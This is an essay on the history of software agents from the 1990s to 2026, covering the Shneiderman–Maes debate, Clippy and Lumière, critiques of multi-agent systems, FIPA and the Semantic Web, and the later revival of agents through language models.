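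The comparison with a mechanic misses part of Shneiderman's point, because a mechanic can be held responsible for ruining an engine and a program can't. Maes agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents, but saw no special problem, since the same is true of other software. Agents still differ in degree, because a user who drags a file into the wrong folder chose that action, while an agent's owner may have to answer for a step they never saw. Maes reduced this problem by working on tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as recommending a web page. She did not claim that her argument for delegation extended to aircraft cockpits, and it is strongest for these low-risk tasks.

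Donald Norman, a psychologist known for his work on design, took a position between the two. In *How Might People Interact with Agents*, a 1994 article that he republished in 1997, he expected agents to be useful but thought people would need to feel in control before they accepted them. Drivers had taken decades to accept automatic transmissions, and he would not fly in an aircraft without a pilot. He wanted users to be able to trace everything an agent had done and undo it, just as many people like to be able to check their bank records even though they rarely find a mistake. He also wanted users to receive fewer reports as their trust grew.

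A reassuring display could make users feel in control when they were not, so Norman demanded both a technical guarantee that the system is under control and a display that lets the user understand it. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to provide this. Erickson gave one reason it was difficult. An undo command works well when users have just done something themselves, but an agent may have acted without their knowledge. In his example, a tutoring program detects that a student learns best from diagrams and stops showing equations. The student may take a while to notice, may wonder whether the program considers her stupid, and has no obvious command to reverse.

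### Where Shneiderman and Maes agreed

By the end of the debates, Shneiderman and Maes agreed on much of how to build an agent. Both said that users must be able to understand what the agent does and take back control, and that it also needs a good direct manipulation interface. Maes said that agents and direct manipulation were complementary, and suggested a version of FilmFinder in which an agent would highlight films the user might like.

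They also agreed that an agent does not need a face. Shneiderman quoted Maes's earlier prediction that agents would appear as living entities with facial expressions, and joked that there were two Pattie Maeses and that he preferred the newer one. Maes answered that he was quoting separate research on animated characters. But she had made this prediction in her *Scientific American* article about software for ordinary people, so Shneiderman was right that her position had changed. She now said the most successful agents were almost invisible, like the one in Firefly, her company's recommendation service.

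Shneiderman conceded "half a point" in return. He accepted adaptive methods such as Firefly's if they worked below the level of the interface and left it predictable. A car engine, for example, adjusts itself to the temperature, but the driver only has to turn the key. The comparison is less convincing for a recommendation service, because drivers hardly notice an engine's adjustments, while users see the list of recommendations change as the program learns. The service's buttons can be predictable, but people wouldn't need its recommendations if they could predict those too.

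Maes and Shneiderman disagreed about who should take the initiative. Maes wanted programs that suggest things people have not asked for, while Shneiderman wanted tools that make people more productive and thought the word "agent" led designers to neglect the interface. Neither cited an experiment in which people did the same task with and without an agent, although Shneiderman ended by pleading with researchers to test their systems on real users doing real tasks.

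### False expectations

Norman also worried that people would expect too much of agents. When a program recognises spoken words, people tend to assume that it understands the language. A human face makes this worse because it suggests human intelligence. He saw nothing immoral in giving an agent a human form as long as nobody was deceived, but thought users should be able to choose an agent without one.

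Erickson pointed out that "agent" could mean two things. One is a mechanism, a program that notices events, interprets them and responds. The other is a metaphor, a program that appears to its user as a person or an animal. A designer can use either without the other. For instance, a program that uses learned rules to schedule meetings could appear as an electronic secretary, or as a shared calendar that shows each visitor only the times its owner would accept. Both versions could use the same rules, but only the secretary would lead people to expect conversation and common sense.

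Even a crude metaphor can lead people to treat software as if it had intentions and feelings. Erickson described an encyclopedia of American history in which guides, shown as simple pictures of characters such as a preacher and an inventor, suggested articles. One student became angry with the preacher for suggesting an article that seemed irrelevant, and felt that he had betrayed her. When a bug made a guide disappear, another student thought the guide was angry and asked whether following its next suggestion would bring it back. These are anecdotes, but it seems unlikely that anyone would react this way to a list of search results.

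Erickson still saw a use for the agent metaphor. Users of ordinary interfaces know that a folder will stay where they put it, but they could no longer rely on this if some folders started to move by themselves. Designers could show the active parts of a system as agents and the passive parts as objects, so that people would know which ones might act on their own. He thought the metaphor might be most useful for programs with very little intelligence, since people would not expect a cartoon dog to have opinions about the newspaper it fetched.

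A later experiment supports the premise about expectations. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues gave 260 people different descriptions of a conversational agent, comparing it, for example, to a toddler or an experienced butler, without changing how it behaved. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that people judged an agent more harshly when its description suggested high competence, even if it performed as well as a human. Norman had expected disappointment when agents fell short of their promises, but these results suggest that describing an agent as highly competent can be a mistake even when the description is accurate. The experiment provides little evidence on whether people should delegate work to agents, because a designer can change the description without changing the agent.

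### "I know exactly what I want"

Bob Balaban, a systems architect at the software company Lotus, thought most people had no need for a program that looked over their shoulder and guessed their desires. "I know exactly what I want," he said in a 1995 article by Wayner and Joch, which Nwana quotes. Lotus planned to let users of its Notes program write their own scripts for handling mail and meetings. Nwana thought Maes's side might dismiss Balaban's remark, but he took it seriously because nobody had shown that people wanted interface agents.

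Balaban's objection applies to guessing what users want, which delegation does not require. The Internet Softbot, for example, worked from goals that its user had stated. People can also know what they want without knowing how to get it. Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown*, a Microsoft manager's recollection, reports that customers often wrote to request features that Microsoft Office already had. They knew what they wanted but could not find it among the commands.

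### Bob, Lumière and the paperclip

Microsoft first tried to solve this problem for home users. Microsoft Bob, launched in January 1995, replaced the usual screen with a cartoon home where people clicked on a chequebook to manage their money or a pad of paper to write a letter. A cartoon puppy guided them. Bob failed, and Hardcore Software mentions technologists who disliked the layer it put over Windows. Lanier called Bob "offensively paternal", and Shneiderman cited it as evidence against interfaces that imitate people.

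The Lumière project began at Microsoft Research in 1993. Its prototype for Excel looked for signs that the user was having trouble, such as searching through several menus, undoing an action, or pausing after a burst of activity. It combined these signs using Bayesian inference, which updates a probability as evidence comes in, and gave less weight to older actions.

Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Suppose users want help 10% of the time. They search through menus and then pause 60% of the time when they want help, and 10% of the time when they don't. After the program sees this behaviour, the probability that the user wants help is

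(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.4

If the user then undoes an action, which is five times as likely when someone wants help as when they don't, the probability that the user wants help rises to about 0.77. The prototype offered help only when this probability was above a threshold, which users could change with a slider. At a threshold of 0.7 it would now offer help, and at 0.8 it would wait.

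The researchers also experimented with setting the threshold by costs and benefits. If welcome help is worth *B* and an unwelcome interruption costs *C*, it pays to interrupt when

p > C ÷ (B + C)

If an unwanted interruption does four times as much harm as wanted help does good, the agent should offer help only when the probability that the user wants it is above 0.8. The prototype offered help in a small window that let the user keep typing and disappeared with a short apology if ignored.

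The Office Assistant, a cartoon character that was a paperclip by default, came out with Office 97. Horvitz and colleagues said it was based on Lumière, but they also listed much that the product had left out.

| | Lumière prototype for Excel | Office Assistant in Office 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | About 40 kinds of problem | Up to thousands of goals in each program |
| User's skill | Kept a lasting profile | Ignored it |
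| User's actions | Combined events over time | Considered a few simple, recent actions |
| Typed questions | Combined them with the user's actions | Analysed them separately |
| Bayesian help | Could appear when the user probably wanted it | Appeared only on request |

The Assistant still interrupted people, but by a different method. Horvitz explains in *Lumiere Project* that the Office team added a fairly simple set of rules that brought the character forward with tips. The researchers had worried that this would distract users. In the best-known interruption, someone typed "Dear" and a name at the top of a new document and pressed return, and the Assistant offered to help write a letter. Accepting the offer opened a complicated series of forms.

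In Hardcore Software, the manager agrees that the letter prompt was a mistake but puts more of the blame on the research, describing the AI as inadequate for a product with so many commands and complaining that a researcher later blamed Microsoft for not using enough of it. Horvitz's account of the interruptions is more convincing. If simple rules triggered them, they aren't evidence that Bayesian inference was bad at choosing when to interrupt. But Horvitz and colleagues published no figures for how often their prototype guessed correctly, so there is little reason to assume that the full system would have pleased people.

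Luke Swartz studied users' reactions to Microsoft's paperclip in his 2003 Stanford thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*. According to The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*, he interviewed Word users and ran an experiment with different agents to find out whether the idea or its implementation had failed. He called the paperclip "almost a textbook case of what not to do". He found that an agent's label, appearance and behaviour, such as whether it was polite or told jokes, could all affect how people responded. Clifford Nass, a Stanford researcher whose work had influenced Microsoft's Office Assistant, gave a similar explanation, quoted in Science Focus' *We all hated Clippy the Microsoft Office assistant*. He said that people judged the paperclip as they would judge a person, and by that standard it was clueless and rude.

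Microsoft's Office team did more intensive usability research on the Assistant than on any previous feature, including tests in Japan and Europe of how large, noisy and animated it should be. Bill Gates was sceptical anyway. At an early demonstration, the team explained that the character would take users through the same steps as before in a friendlier way. Gates acted out a user who clicks "next" repeatedly and finally just wants the "clown" to go away. In Erickson's terms, he was complaining that the metaphor had no new mechanism behind it.

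The Assistant mostly gave advice and left the work to the user, so its failure is weak evidence about delegation. It supports what Norman and Shneiderman said about human-like characters, but Maes had already accepted that agents could do without them. Lumière's studies, however, found a problem that a better character would not solve. The hidden advisers were human experts whose advice appeared as text on a separate screen, yet they were often unsure what the user was trying to do. When the experts guessed wrong, users tried the features they mentioned, so the experts thought they had guessed right and gave more bad advice. Any program that offers unrequested help by guessing someone's goal faces the same risk.

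The experts did better once they learned to offer less advice, in smaller steps, and to begin with phrases like "if you are trying to". In his principles for combining agents with direct control, Horvitz (1999) later gave designers similar advice, which was to assume that users will often want to finish or correct an agent's work themselves.

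## Did agent hype outrun working systems?

Some of the people who built agents thought at the time that the hype had outrun working systems. Nwana ended his 1996 survey with a postscript on what tends to happen to fields with flamboyant names, such as artificial intelligence. He wrote that ambitious claims come before the technical work, and opportunists join in to make "a quick buck". Real achievements, some of them excellent, are overlooked because they fall short of expectations. Interest then fades, funding disappears and the opportunists leave, while the serious researchers "pick up the pieces".

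Nwana's first piece of advice was to drop the word "intelligent" from "intelligent agent", as he had done in his own title. He also wanted experts to review popular articles before publication, stop overselling the subject themselves, and remain critical of its progress. Dropping the adjective was sensible but could not do much, because vendors who called a disk compressor a "compression agent" had misled people without it. Expert review would not have prevented the largest promises either, because Maes, one of the field's leading researchers, made some of them.

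Nwana's forecast was cautious. A writer in *BYTE* had said that agents were beginning to walk, and Nwana replied that they were only about to crawl out of the laboratory. He expected simple mail filters and calendar agents soon. Within three to five years, he thought, groups of agents might do limited but real work in offices, air traffic control or telephone networks. He expected agents that could also learn and cooperate to take more than seven years.

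The loss of interest he feared had not happened by 1999. Nwana and Ndumu listed three regular international conferences, a new journal and a European research network, and they thought there were now too many meetings. They complained that all this activity had produced very few working systems.

### How agent projects went wrong

In *Pitfalls of Agent-Oriented Development*, Wooldridge and Jennings list mistakes they had seen in a decade of building multi-agent systems, beginning with overselling. Agents do not make an impossible task possible, because each agent still has to do its share of the work with existing techniques. If no program can read a doctor's handwriting, a team of agents can't read it either, even if one of them specializes in handwriting.

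Market forecasts had drawn some managers into agent projects without a clear aim. These managers could not tell whether a project was going well, so a complete failure could seem sudden. Other teams built their agents first and then looked for a use. Those agents usually had the wrong abilities for the job they were given, or more than it needed.

Teams also mistook prototypes for finished systems. It is fairly easy to get a few agents to do something semi-useful, especially if they all run on one computer where a single control panel can monitor them. On a real network the agents run at the same time in different places, and two of them may each wait for ever for the other to act. Wooldridge and Jennings thought that truly distributed systems were about ten times harder to build and test. The number of possible connections also grows quickly. If every agent can contact every other, *n* agents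 have

n(n − 1) ÷ 2 connections

so 5 agents have 10 connections and 20 agents have 190. Developers often regarded more than ten agents as a lot.

Some developers took the idea of agents too far and made everything an agent, even addition. Wooldridge and Jennings warned against this with the factorial, an example Hewitt had used to explain his actors. Computing the factorial of *n* with actors creates *n* of them, and passing messages between them soon takes more computation than the arithmetic.

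Researchers misused technical labels as well as the word "agent". Many of the programs they called "BDI systems", meaning systems built on beliefs, desires and intentions, were not built that way. Wooldridge and Jennings compared this to advertising a computer's 64 megabytes of memory, as if being a BDI system were also a measurable property with known benefits.

Wooldridge and Jennings originally wrote that there was no evidence any agent system would have been harder to build by other means. In a revised version of the article, *Software Engineering with Agents* (1999), they wrote instead that many agent systems "could likely have been built just as easily with nonagent techniques". The new sentence covers fewer systems, but it makes a positive claim instead of only reporting a lack of evidence. Neither version cites an example of someone building the same system with and without agent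 techniques.

Wooldridge and Jennings admitted that their evidence for such claims "seems anecdotal", and they had no figures for how many projects failed or why. They still expected agents to be the next major abstraction for building systems made up of parts that act separately. In their view, software engineering had advanced mainly through better abstractions, such as procedures and objects, which let programmers think about a complex system in larger pieces. But they called it "naive and misleading" to present the benefits of agents as established, and advised developers to avoid agents when a conventional design looked equally good.

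The revised article includes a case study of ADEPT, a project Jennings had worked on. ADEPT managed BT's process for quoting customers a price for a communications network. The customer service agent arranged a check on the customer and looked for a suitable standard product. If there was none, the legal department's agent checked that the proposed service was lawful, and the design department's agent produced a plan, usually after a surveyor's visit. The agents negotiated the terms of each service. To save time, one contract could cover many jobs, such as 50 customer checks.

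ADEPT avoided several of the pitfalls. It had a clear purpose, used existing software to connect its parts, and had fewer than ten agents at each level of the organisation. Yet its developers conceded that they should have tested it more thoroughly, especially to show what the agents added. Two of them had warned others about unclear benefits, but they could not say how much better ADEPT was than a conventional system.

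### Booking a trip to America

Nwana and Ndumu, who worked at BT, used one example to explain why so few systems had left the laboratory. A traveller wants to get from a town outside London to a city on the US East Coast. A secretary arranging the trip in 1999 would still call a human travel agent, who would contact airlines, hotels and car rental firms. Researchers had promised a personal travel agent, a program that would negotiate with these companies' programs and produce an itinerary with little or no human help. Nwana and Ndumu identified six problems this program would face, and thought researchers were dealing adequately with only one.

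The program first has to find the available travel services. Agent systems used facilitators for this, along with a directory of each agent's current network address, but people had to set up and update both. If a cheap new airline was missing from them, the travel program would never find it. The program also could not detect on its own that an old source had become unreliable. It could use only the services its designers had registered, while a traveller would expect an assistant to find better ones.

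The internet can carry messages between the program and a flight reservation service, but the two also need a common language. Web pages were a poor substitute because they were laid out for human readers. KQML and FIPA ACL were designed for programs, but Nwana and Ndumu, who took part in FIPA's work, expected FIPA ACL to have the same problems as KQML. It was still vague about when to use its many message types, and demonstration systems needed only a few. An average programmer would have had to learn advanced logic to use the formal definitions. It was also unclear how to test whether a program followed the standard. Nwana and Ndumu wondered whether standardising the steps of a negotiation would be enough, without any message types.

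Even with a common language, the two programs need a shared ontology. "First leg" means the first part of a journey to a traveller, but the first of two matches in a football cup. To interpret the phrase, the reservation program needs the context that the other program is planning a trip. KQML and FIPA ACL separated the message type, the task and the vocabulary, an approach Nwana and Ndumu called "patently unrealistic".

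Their BT colleague Barry Crabtree gave a clearer example in *What Chance Software Agents?* (1998), which described a timetable service that has to identify railway stations. It could use a code, an address or map coordinates. A code is enough for looking up trains, but it is useless to a program that searches for hotels near the station. The best choice depends on what other people's programs will do with the answer, which the designer of an open service can't know in advance. Nwana and Ndumu complained that few papers dealt with ontologies, and suggested that researchers were avoiding the problem. Jennings and colleagues, who were optimistic about agents, agreed in 1998 that the problem was still open.

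The next difficulty is the airline's flight database, which is probably much older than the agent and wasn't designed to work with outside programs. The airline could rewrite it at great cost, add code to it, or put a separate translating program in front of it, but each option took a lot of manual work. Crabtree reported that most old systems had no proper interface for other programs, so developers used "screen scraping". Their software sent keystrokes as if a person were typing, then extracted the answer from text meant for a human reader. If the airline rearranged its screen, the software could fail or extract the wrong number.

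Nwana and Ndumu thought researchers handled planning well. The program should book the flight and hotel before local transport, and order a taxi for when the train arrives. Artificial intelligence already had suitable methods for this before 1994. But papers about agents kept focusing on planning and coordination and neglected the harder problems.

Finally, the program has to monitor the trip. If airport staff go on strike, it must find a report of the strike, understand it, work out which bookings are affected and change them. Understanding the report requires a rich ontology, because news is written in ordinary language. The program must also find sources, communicate with other companies' programs and make a new plan, which raises the earlier problems again.

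This convincingly explains why there was no open market in which strangers' agents arranged trips, but it applies less to smaller systems. A company that chooses its airlines and sets the vocabulary can avoid much of the difficulty, and BT had built a demonstration travel assistant that dealt with these problems for its own purposes. Nwana and Ndumu themselves suggested building special ontologies for particular tasks. Their argument is strongest against what researchers had promised, which was that programs from unrelated companies would work together without prior arrangement.

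### Old ideas and unnecessary mathematics

Nwana and Ndumu called their assessment of multi-agent systems "rather gloomy". They found hardly any in use apart from work like ARCHON, which they thought had apparently succeeded because it had a real problem to solve. OASIS, an air traffic system, had also met a real need, but they reported that it had since been dropped because of "legacy and political problems". Those problems lay outside the agents' reasoning, which fits the argument that introducing an agent system into an organisation was harder than making it plan.

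Nwana and Ndumu accused researchers of reinventing and "re-labelling" old ideas, when much of what the field needed was already in papers from the late 1970s and 1980s. Some authors confused agents with objects or with ordinary distributed programs. Others used several agents only to make a program faster, more reliable or easier to divide into parts, all of which conventional methods could do. Critics of one system, a "thermal economy" in which agents controlled temperature through a kind of market, had said that a single controller would have done better. Nwana and Ndumu thought an inferior multi-agent solution was defensible only when no single owner controlled the whole problem.

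Other researchers accepted much of this. *Agent Systems and Applications* (Aylett, Brazier and colleagues, 1998) reports a panel discussion that included Nwana, Jennings and Luck. The panelists all agreed that multi-agent systems were not fundamentally different from other technologies. They gave the example of payroll, which might benefit from objects but did not need agents because it usually requires neither distribution nor intelligence.

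The charge of relabelling is hard to check because Nwana and Ndumu did not name the papers they had in mind or say how many there were. They did not object to reusing old ideas openly, and said they had "pilfered unashamedly" from earlier work for ZEUS, their own toolkit for building agents. Their proposed remedy was also partly their own work, since they called toolkits "absolutely vital" and gave ZEUS as an example.

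Nwana and Ndumu borrowed the phrase "premature mathematization" from Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook that defined agents so broadly. He meant technical results that have "increasingly little to do with the original problem". They applied the phrase to logics of belief, desire and intention that researchers developed for their own sake. A travel program might one day need to track an airline program's beliefs, but in 1999 it was more likely to fail because the two programs defined "fare" differently. Nwana and Ndumu criticized this work with some hesitation, since they thought academics should be free to do research without an immediate use.

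Luck also saw a sizeable gap between theory and practice. Builders simplified the theories until little of them remained, and logicians wrote about agents that nobody had built. But he pointed to attempts to close this gap. Anand Rao, for example, started from a working system and defined a language, AgentSpeak(L), that formally described how it operated. Programmers could write and run agents in this language, so the mathematics applied to actual programs. Luck admitted there was still little work of this kind, but it shows that the formal research could be useful.

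### Personal, information and mobile agents

Nwana and Ndumu thought researchers had quietly replaced the original idea of a personal agent with a much easier one. The original agent would watch someone use, for example, a new operating system, learn that person's habits and suggest better ways of working. To do this well, they argued, it would have to know the system, understand what the user was trying to do, and choose when and how to help. This is the problem of building an intelligent tutor, which nobody had solved. The later agents, several of which worked, started with a profile of the user's interests and recommended films or CDs on the Web.

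Maes and Kozierok's agent was meant to do less than this description requires, since predicting repeated actions takes no deep theory of the user's intentions. But Nwana and Ndumu also objected more generally that it may not be worth having a program study the user to take over a simple task, and that with a complicated task the program may be little help unless it deeply understands both the task and the user. They noted that nobody had yet answered the question Mitchell's group raised about CAP, whether such an agent significantly reduces anyone's workload. They found the near absence of studies with real users "truly worrying".

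Nwana and Ndumu thought a useful information agent should be able to write a report on the latest financial results of a company's six main competitors, using internet sources and spending no more than £400 on access fees. They knew of virtually no system that could handle such requests, and thought the best work was arguably still the Internet Softbot of 1994. A possible exception was a product from AgentSoft, which described how it would find the home telephone number of IBM's chief executive. The work was commercially sensitive, so Nwana and Ndumu could not tell how far it had got. A price-comparison program like ShopBot hardly counts by their standard, although it had saved its users time and money.

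Nwana and Ndumu were harshest about mobile agents, calling them "a solution with no clear problem". Researchers had built hundreds of experimental systems for running mobile agents, but no application that clearly depended on them. Nwana and Ndumu had explored the technology themselves and heard Lange defend it at a conference. They admitted to overstating their case and did not recommend abandoning the research. Their test is very strict. Few applications would be impossible without object-oriented programming, yet programmers adopted it widely because it made their work easier. Mobile agents had no such record of adoption, which is better evidence against them than the lack of an application that depended on them.

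It was also unclear who would make money from agents, a year before the date of the market forecasts. Nwana and Ndumu wrote that most of the start-ups were still losing money and that many of their products were "no more than meta-search engines", which pass a query to several search engines and combine the results. They doubted that any product's main value came from an agent, but they expected progress as companies began to work on particular markets, such as online trade and telephone networks.

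### The case for the defence

Luck's article, which appeared immediately before theirs in the same issue of *The Knowledge Engineering Review*, is a more hopeful account of the field and was not written as a reply. Luck thought that the first wave of agent research might be over, and that the next would have to deal with duller matters such as development methods, existing technology and large applications.

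Luck proposed an "acid test" for cynics: agents should solve problems that existed before the technology and had nothing to do with it. A program that filters email fails this test, since email created the problem. His examples were ARCHON's work on electricity distribution, ADEPT, and a system for analysing proteins and genomes that used data from sites around the world. The test is good at excluding projects that exist only to use agents. But passing it doesn't show that agents worked better than another method would have, and ADEPT's developers admitted they had not demonstrated this.

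Jennings and colleagues gave the longest list of applications in their 1998 roadmap, from factories and spacecraft to hospitals and computer games. They wrote that agent applications were in use and that new systems were appearing "at an increasingly rapid rate". A workshop report by Jennings, Hogg and colleagues, *Applications of Multi-Agent Systems*, has almost the same passage but describes the rate as "steady". Neither document counts the systems.

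The list is less impressive on a close reading. The roadmap describes about a dozen systems at some length, but it states outright only that ARCHON's application was in use, that OASIS was in field trials and that *Creatures*, a game about raising artificial pets, was highly successful. Some of the rest were prototypes or plans, such as a "future car pooling application". Jennings and colleagues added in a note that most systems built so far used the simpler techniques in the literature. They blamed slow adoption on a lack of development methods and reliable toolkits, and on the time people need to trust a program with a task. Most existing systems still depended on agent researchers to build them or advise on them.

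The table compares what supporters wrote about four systems with the assessment of Nwana and Ndumu.

| System | Supporters' account | Nwana and Ndumu in 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| ARCHON | In use in northern Spain | An apparent success with a real problem to solve |
| OASIS | In field trials at Sydney airport in 1998 | Dropped |
| ADEPT | A "large-scale industrial project" for a BT process | Not mentioned |
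| Jango | A shopping assistant that could search online stores | Its owner was one of several companies still losing money on agents |

The silence about ADEPT is interesting because Nwana and Ndumu worked for BT and would probably have known if the company relied on it every day. Crabtree, also at BT, asked how many distributed agent systems were in daily use at large enterprises, and clearly expected the answer to be very few. ADEPT, Luck's example of a successful application, may have been only a well-developed trial, though this does not prove that it never went into regular use.

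Crabtree took a position between the two camps. He wrote that agent products fell short of the early promises but were "helpful, real applications". The successful personal agents filtered or ranked information, while those meant to act for the user had not succeeded. He argued that this was because a program that learns from past behaviour will always make some mistakes, and a wrong film recommendation does little harm, but a wrong action may be expensive. He added that predicting accurately what a user wants is very hard, and that "labelling it an agent does not make the problem any easier!"

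### Few systems, weak systems or a useless idea?

The critics made three separate complaints: there were few working agent systems, those systems could do little, and the idea of an agent had contributed nothing to them. The evidence is much better for some of these complaints than for others.

Nobody had surveyed companies, but there is good evidence that few multi-agent systems were in everyday use. Optimists had every reason to name successful installations, yet they kept citing the same few projects. Companies may have kept others secret, and examples are easier to find if recommendation services and shopping programs count as agents. But under any of the stricter definitions, the number in regular industrial use seems to have been very small compared with the number of papers, prototypes and conferences.

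Whether agents were weak depends on the standard of comparison. Nothing available came close to the butler, or to a program that could arrange the trip to America. Some programs did well on narrower tasks, as the tests of Ringo and ShopBot show. Crabtree's distinction between filtering and acting fits the programs with the best results, though he gave no figures for it. It also suggests that the difficulty was predicting what people want, a problem that any other kind of software would also have failed to solve.

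There is very little evidence that the agent idea added nothing. A lack of evidence that agents were necessary does not show that they were useless, though Wooldridge and Jennings's remark is sometimes read that way. An abstraction can be worth having because it makes a system easier to design or change, even if programmers could have built the system without it. An editorial in *The Knowledge Engineering Review*, *special issue perspectives on intelligent agents research one year later*, credited the field with a definite contribution to artificial intelligence. Earlier researchers had given programs models of their surroundings but had rarely considered what other programs in those surroundings might do. This supports the claim that agent research produced new ideas, but not that it produced better software.

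All of this was expert opinion from a small circle. Nwana, Ndumu and Crabtree worked at the same laboratory, and Nwana had commented on drafts of Crabtree's article. Jennings co-wrote the list of pitfalls and the enthusiastic roadmap in the same year, and had worked on two of the field's three favourite examples. Nwana and Ndumu said that their conclusions partly reflected their own work, much of it unpublished. These people knew the systems well, and their criticisms are more believable because they had an interest in the field's success. But agreement among several of them is weaker evidence than the same result from several independent studies.

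Nwana and Ndumu looked for ways to evaluate multi-agent systems and found almost none. They proposed a scale that ran from "excellent", where no other approach was likely to work, to "very poor", where a conventional one was better. Placing a system on this scale required knowing how well the alternative performed. Aylett and colleagues wrote that this was nearly always unknown, because no one could afford to build the same system twice. They added that it was not obvious what to measure. For example, companies first bought expert systems hoping to need fewer experts, but the benefit turned out to be better use of the experts they had.

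## What became of the agents, the forecasts and the word after 1999?

Ovum's forecasts for the agent market in 2000 ranged from $2.6 billion to $3.9 billion, but nobody seems to have published a measured total to compare them with. In 1999 Nwana and Ndumu explained why the revenue would be hard to add up. Most companies in the business did not earn money from agents directly, but used them to add to another service and help it attract and keep customers.

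Suppose that in one year an online store sells $10 million worth of CDs, including $1 million worth sold because of recommendations from a program it rents for $100,000. Any of these three figures could count as agent revenue, and the largest is a hundred times the smallest, while Ovum's highest forecast was only 1.5 times its lowest. Without an agreed way to count, nobody can say whether the forecasts were right.

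Predictions about how people would use agents are easier to check. Guilfoyle expected agents to affect most new IT development within ten years, and Wooldridge and Jennings expected them to be the next major abstraction in software engineering. Neither prediction came true. Wooldridge, Bagoly and colleagues admit in *Fetch.ai* (2025), a report written with the agent company of that name, that multi-agent systems "did not gain traction" as a way of programming comparable to objects.

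Nwana warned in 1996 that organisations that did not invest in agents might be committing commercial hara-kiri. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025) suggest in *Semantic Web and Software Agents* that the companies that invested came closer to ruin than those that did not. Irene Greif of Lotus predicted more accurately that agents would enter everyday products gradually, starting with simple technologies.

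### The companies and their techniques

Larger companies bought several of the agent start-ups. Excite, which ran a popular web portal, bought Netbot in 1997 and used Jango for its shopping pages. Microsoft bought Firefly in 1998 and closed its service a year later. Passport, Microsoft's system for logging in to websites, used Firefly's technology for storing personal profiles. AgentSoft had changed owners twice by early 1999. Nwana and Ndumu remarked that a buy-out could make a founder rich and was a more reliable source of income than selling agents.

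General Magic turned from mobile agents to Portico, a personal assistant meant to filter messages, answer telephone calls and book appointments. The company closed in 2002.

Autonomy, whose software found and sorted documents by their content, was still losing money in 1999 but grew into one of Britain's largest software companies. Hewlett-Packard bought it for about $11 billion in 2011 and wrote off $8.8 billion the next year, blaming much of the loss on accounting irregularities. By then customers bought Autonomy's product as search software, so even its sales are poor evidence of demand for agents.

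The techniques lasted longer than most of the companies. Stores and film services adopted recommendation methods like Ringo's. Price comparison sites became common, and many stores now supply them with prices instead of blocking them as they blocked BargainFinder. Mail programs learn from their users which messages are junk, much as Maes and Kozierok's agent learned which ones to file. Hardly anyone calls these programs agents, though some researchers still do. *A Decade in Hindsight* (Ciortea, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) describes recommendation systems and the programs that collect pages for search engines as "invisible software agents".

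### "Where are all the intelligent agents?"

In the early 2000s, hopes for agents moved to the Semantic Web, a plan to publish facts on the Web in a form that programs could interpret. The plan's standard example, according to *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025), was a group of personal agents arranging a medical appointment. The plan targeted the ontology problem by having a clinic publish its opening hours together with definitions of the terms it used.

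James Hendler, one of the three people who introduced the plan to the public, was optimistic. In *Agents and the Semantic Web* (2001), he described a speaker who had called agents that perform complex tasks around the Web a "science fiction vision". Hendler agreed that the infrastructure was missing, but thought the speaker "far too pessimistic" about how long it would take.

Six years later, in an editorial titled *Where Are All the Intelligent Agents?*, Hendler (2007) observed that there had been much research and talk about agents but few real-world implementations. According to Ciortea and colleagues, he found that most ideas from the original Semantic Web article were already spreading on the Web, but that agents were the exception.

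McBurney and Luck (2007), in *The Agents Are All Busy Doing Stuff!*, replied in the next issue that agent technologies were everywhere and that the best applications had always been in dealings between businesses, "out-of-sight of most consumers". This may be true, but it is hard to check, because few people see such systems and their owners could just as well call them business software. Hendler had asked about agents that act for people on the open Web, and McBurney and Luck did not point to any that most people would have used.

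Ciortea and colleagues gave two reasons for the absence. Websites "flourished just fine" without agents because developers connected one company's service to another's by hand. Researchers had also tried to combine agents with the Web before either was ready, and often used the Web only to carry agents' messages. Ciortea and colleagues thought agents were close to becoming mainstream because people were connecting appliances and industrial robots to the Web and could not program every connection themselves. Agents became mainstream a few years later, but mainly because of language models.

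In *Fostering intelligence by enabling it*, Verborgh (2015) saw no agents on the Web and no sign that any would appear soon. *Intelligent Software Web Agents* (2021) still described the original vision as unrealised.

Part of the Semantic Web survived. Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for labelling things like products, events and addresses, appeared on more than 31% of web pages by 2016. Search engines use the labels to interpret pages. This supports Nwana and Ndumu's suggestion that people build modest ontologies for particular purposes, although the two had agents in mind as the main users.

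### FIPA and the end of the first wave

Nwana and Ndumu predicted that FIPA's agent communication language would fail or "only enjoy limited and short-lived success". The second half of the prediction was about right. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen credit FIPA's specifications as the basis of almost every industrial-grade platform for multi-agent systems, and FIPA joined the IEEE Computer Society as a standards committee in 2005. But few people outside the field used those platforms. Dignum and Dignum report in *Agents are Dead. Long live Agents!* (2020) that research on agent communication languages had "totally disappeared", as researchers turned to more abstract topics such as game theory.

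Virginia and Frank Dignum, who had attended most of the field's main conferences since 2002, wrote that agents had not delivered on their promise in online trade, web services, games or social simulation. One cause, they wrote, was that no agent platform was easy for outsiders to use, whereas anyone could download neural network software and start solving problems. The other was that agent theories left out essential parts of the problems. For example, a game character with beliefs, desires and intentions can choose to attack a castle, but the theory doesn't cover how to move its legs.

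Wooldridge and colleagues also blame poor programming tools, but they add causes that better tools could not have removed. Early computers lacked the power for useful AI, and programs could not hold a conversation beyond a narrow set of topics or find out what their users wanted. A human assistant booking a flight from London to Delhi knows without being told that a nine-hour stop in Moscow is not worth a £10 saving, but nobody could list every such preference for a program in advance.

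Language models dealt with several of these causes at once. They can converse and make sensible guesses about preferences, and their makers sell access in a form most programmers can use. The revival of agents therefore fits both explanations and does not show which cause mattered most.

By then the first wave had largely dropped out of the popular history of AI. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen collected 16 charts of the field's booms and slumps from papers, blogs and presentations, and none marked software agents as a boom.

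### The tasks of 1999 in late 2026

Nwana and Ndumu listed tasks that a really useful agent would perform, and thought virtually no system could do them. The best test of progress is the new generation of personal agents. OpenAI launched its own, called Dots, on 29 September 2026. They run on the company's GPT-6 Astra model, and each has its own computer in the cloud, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month, according to Bonifacic's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (2026).

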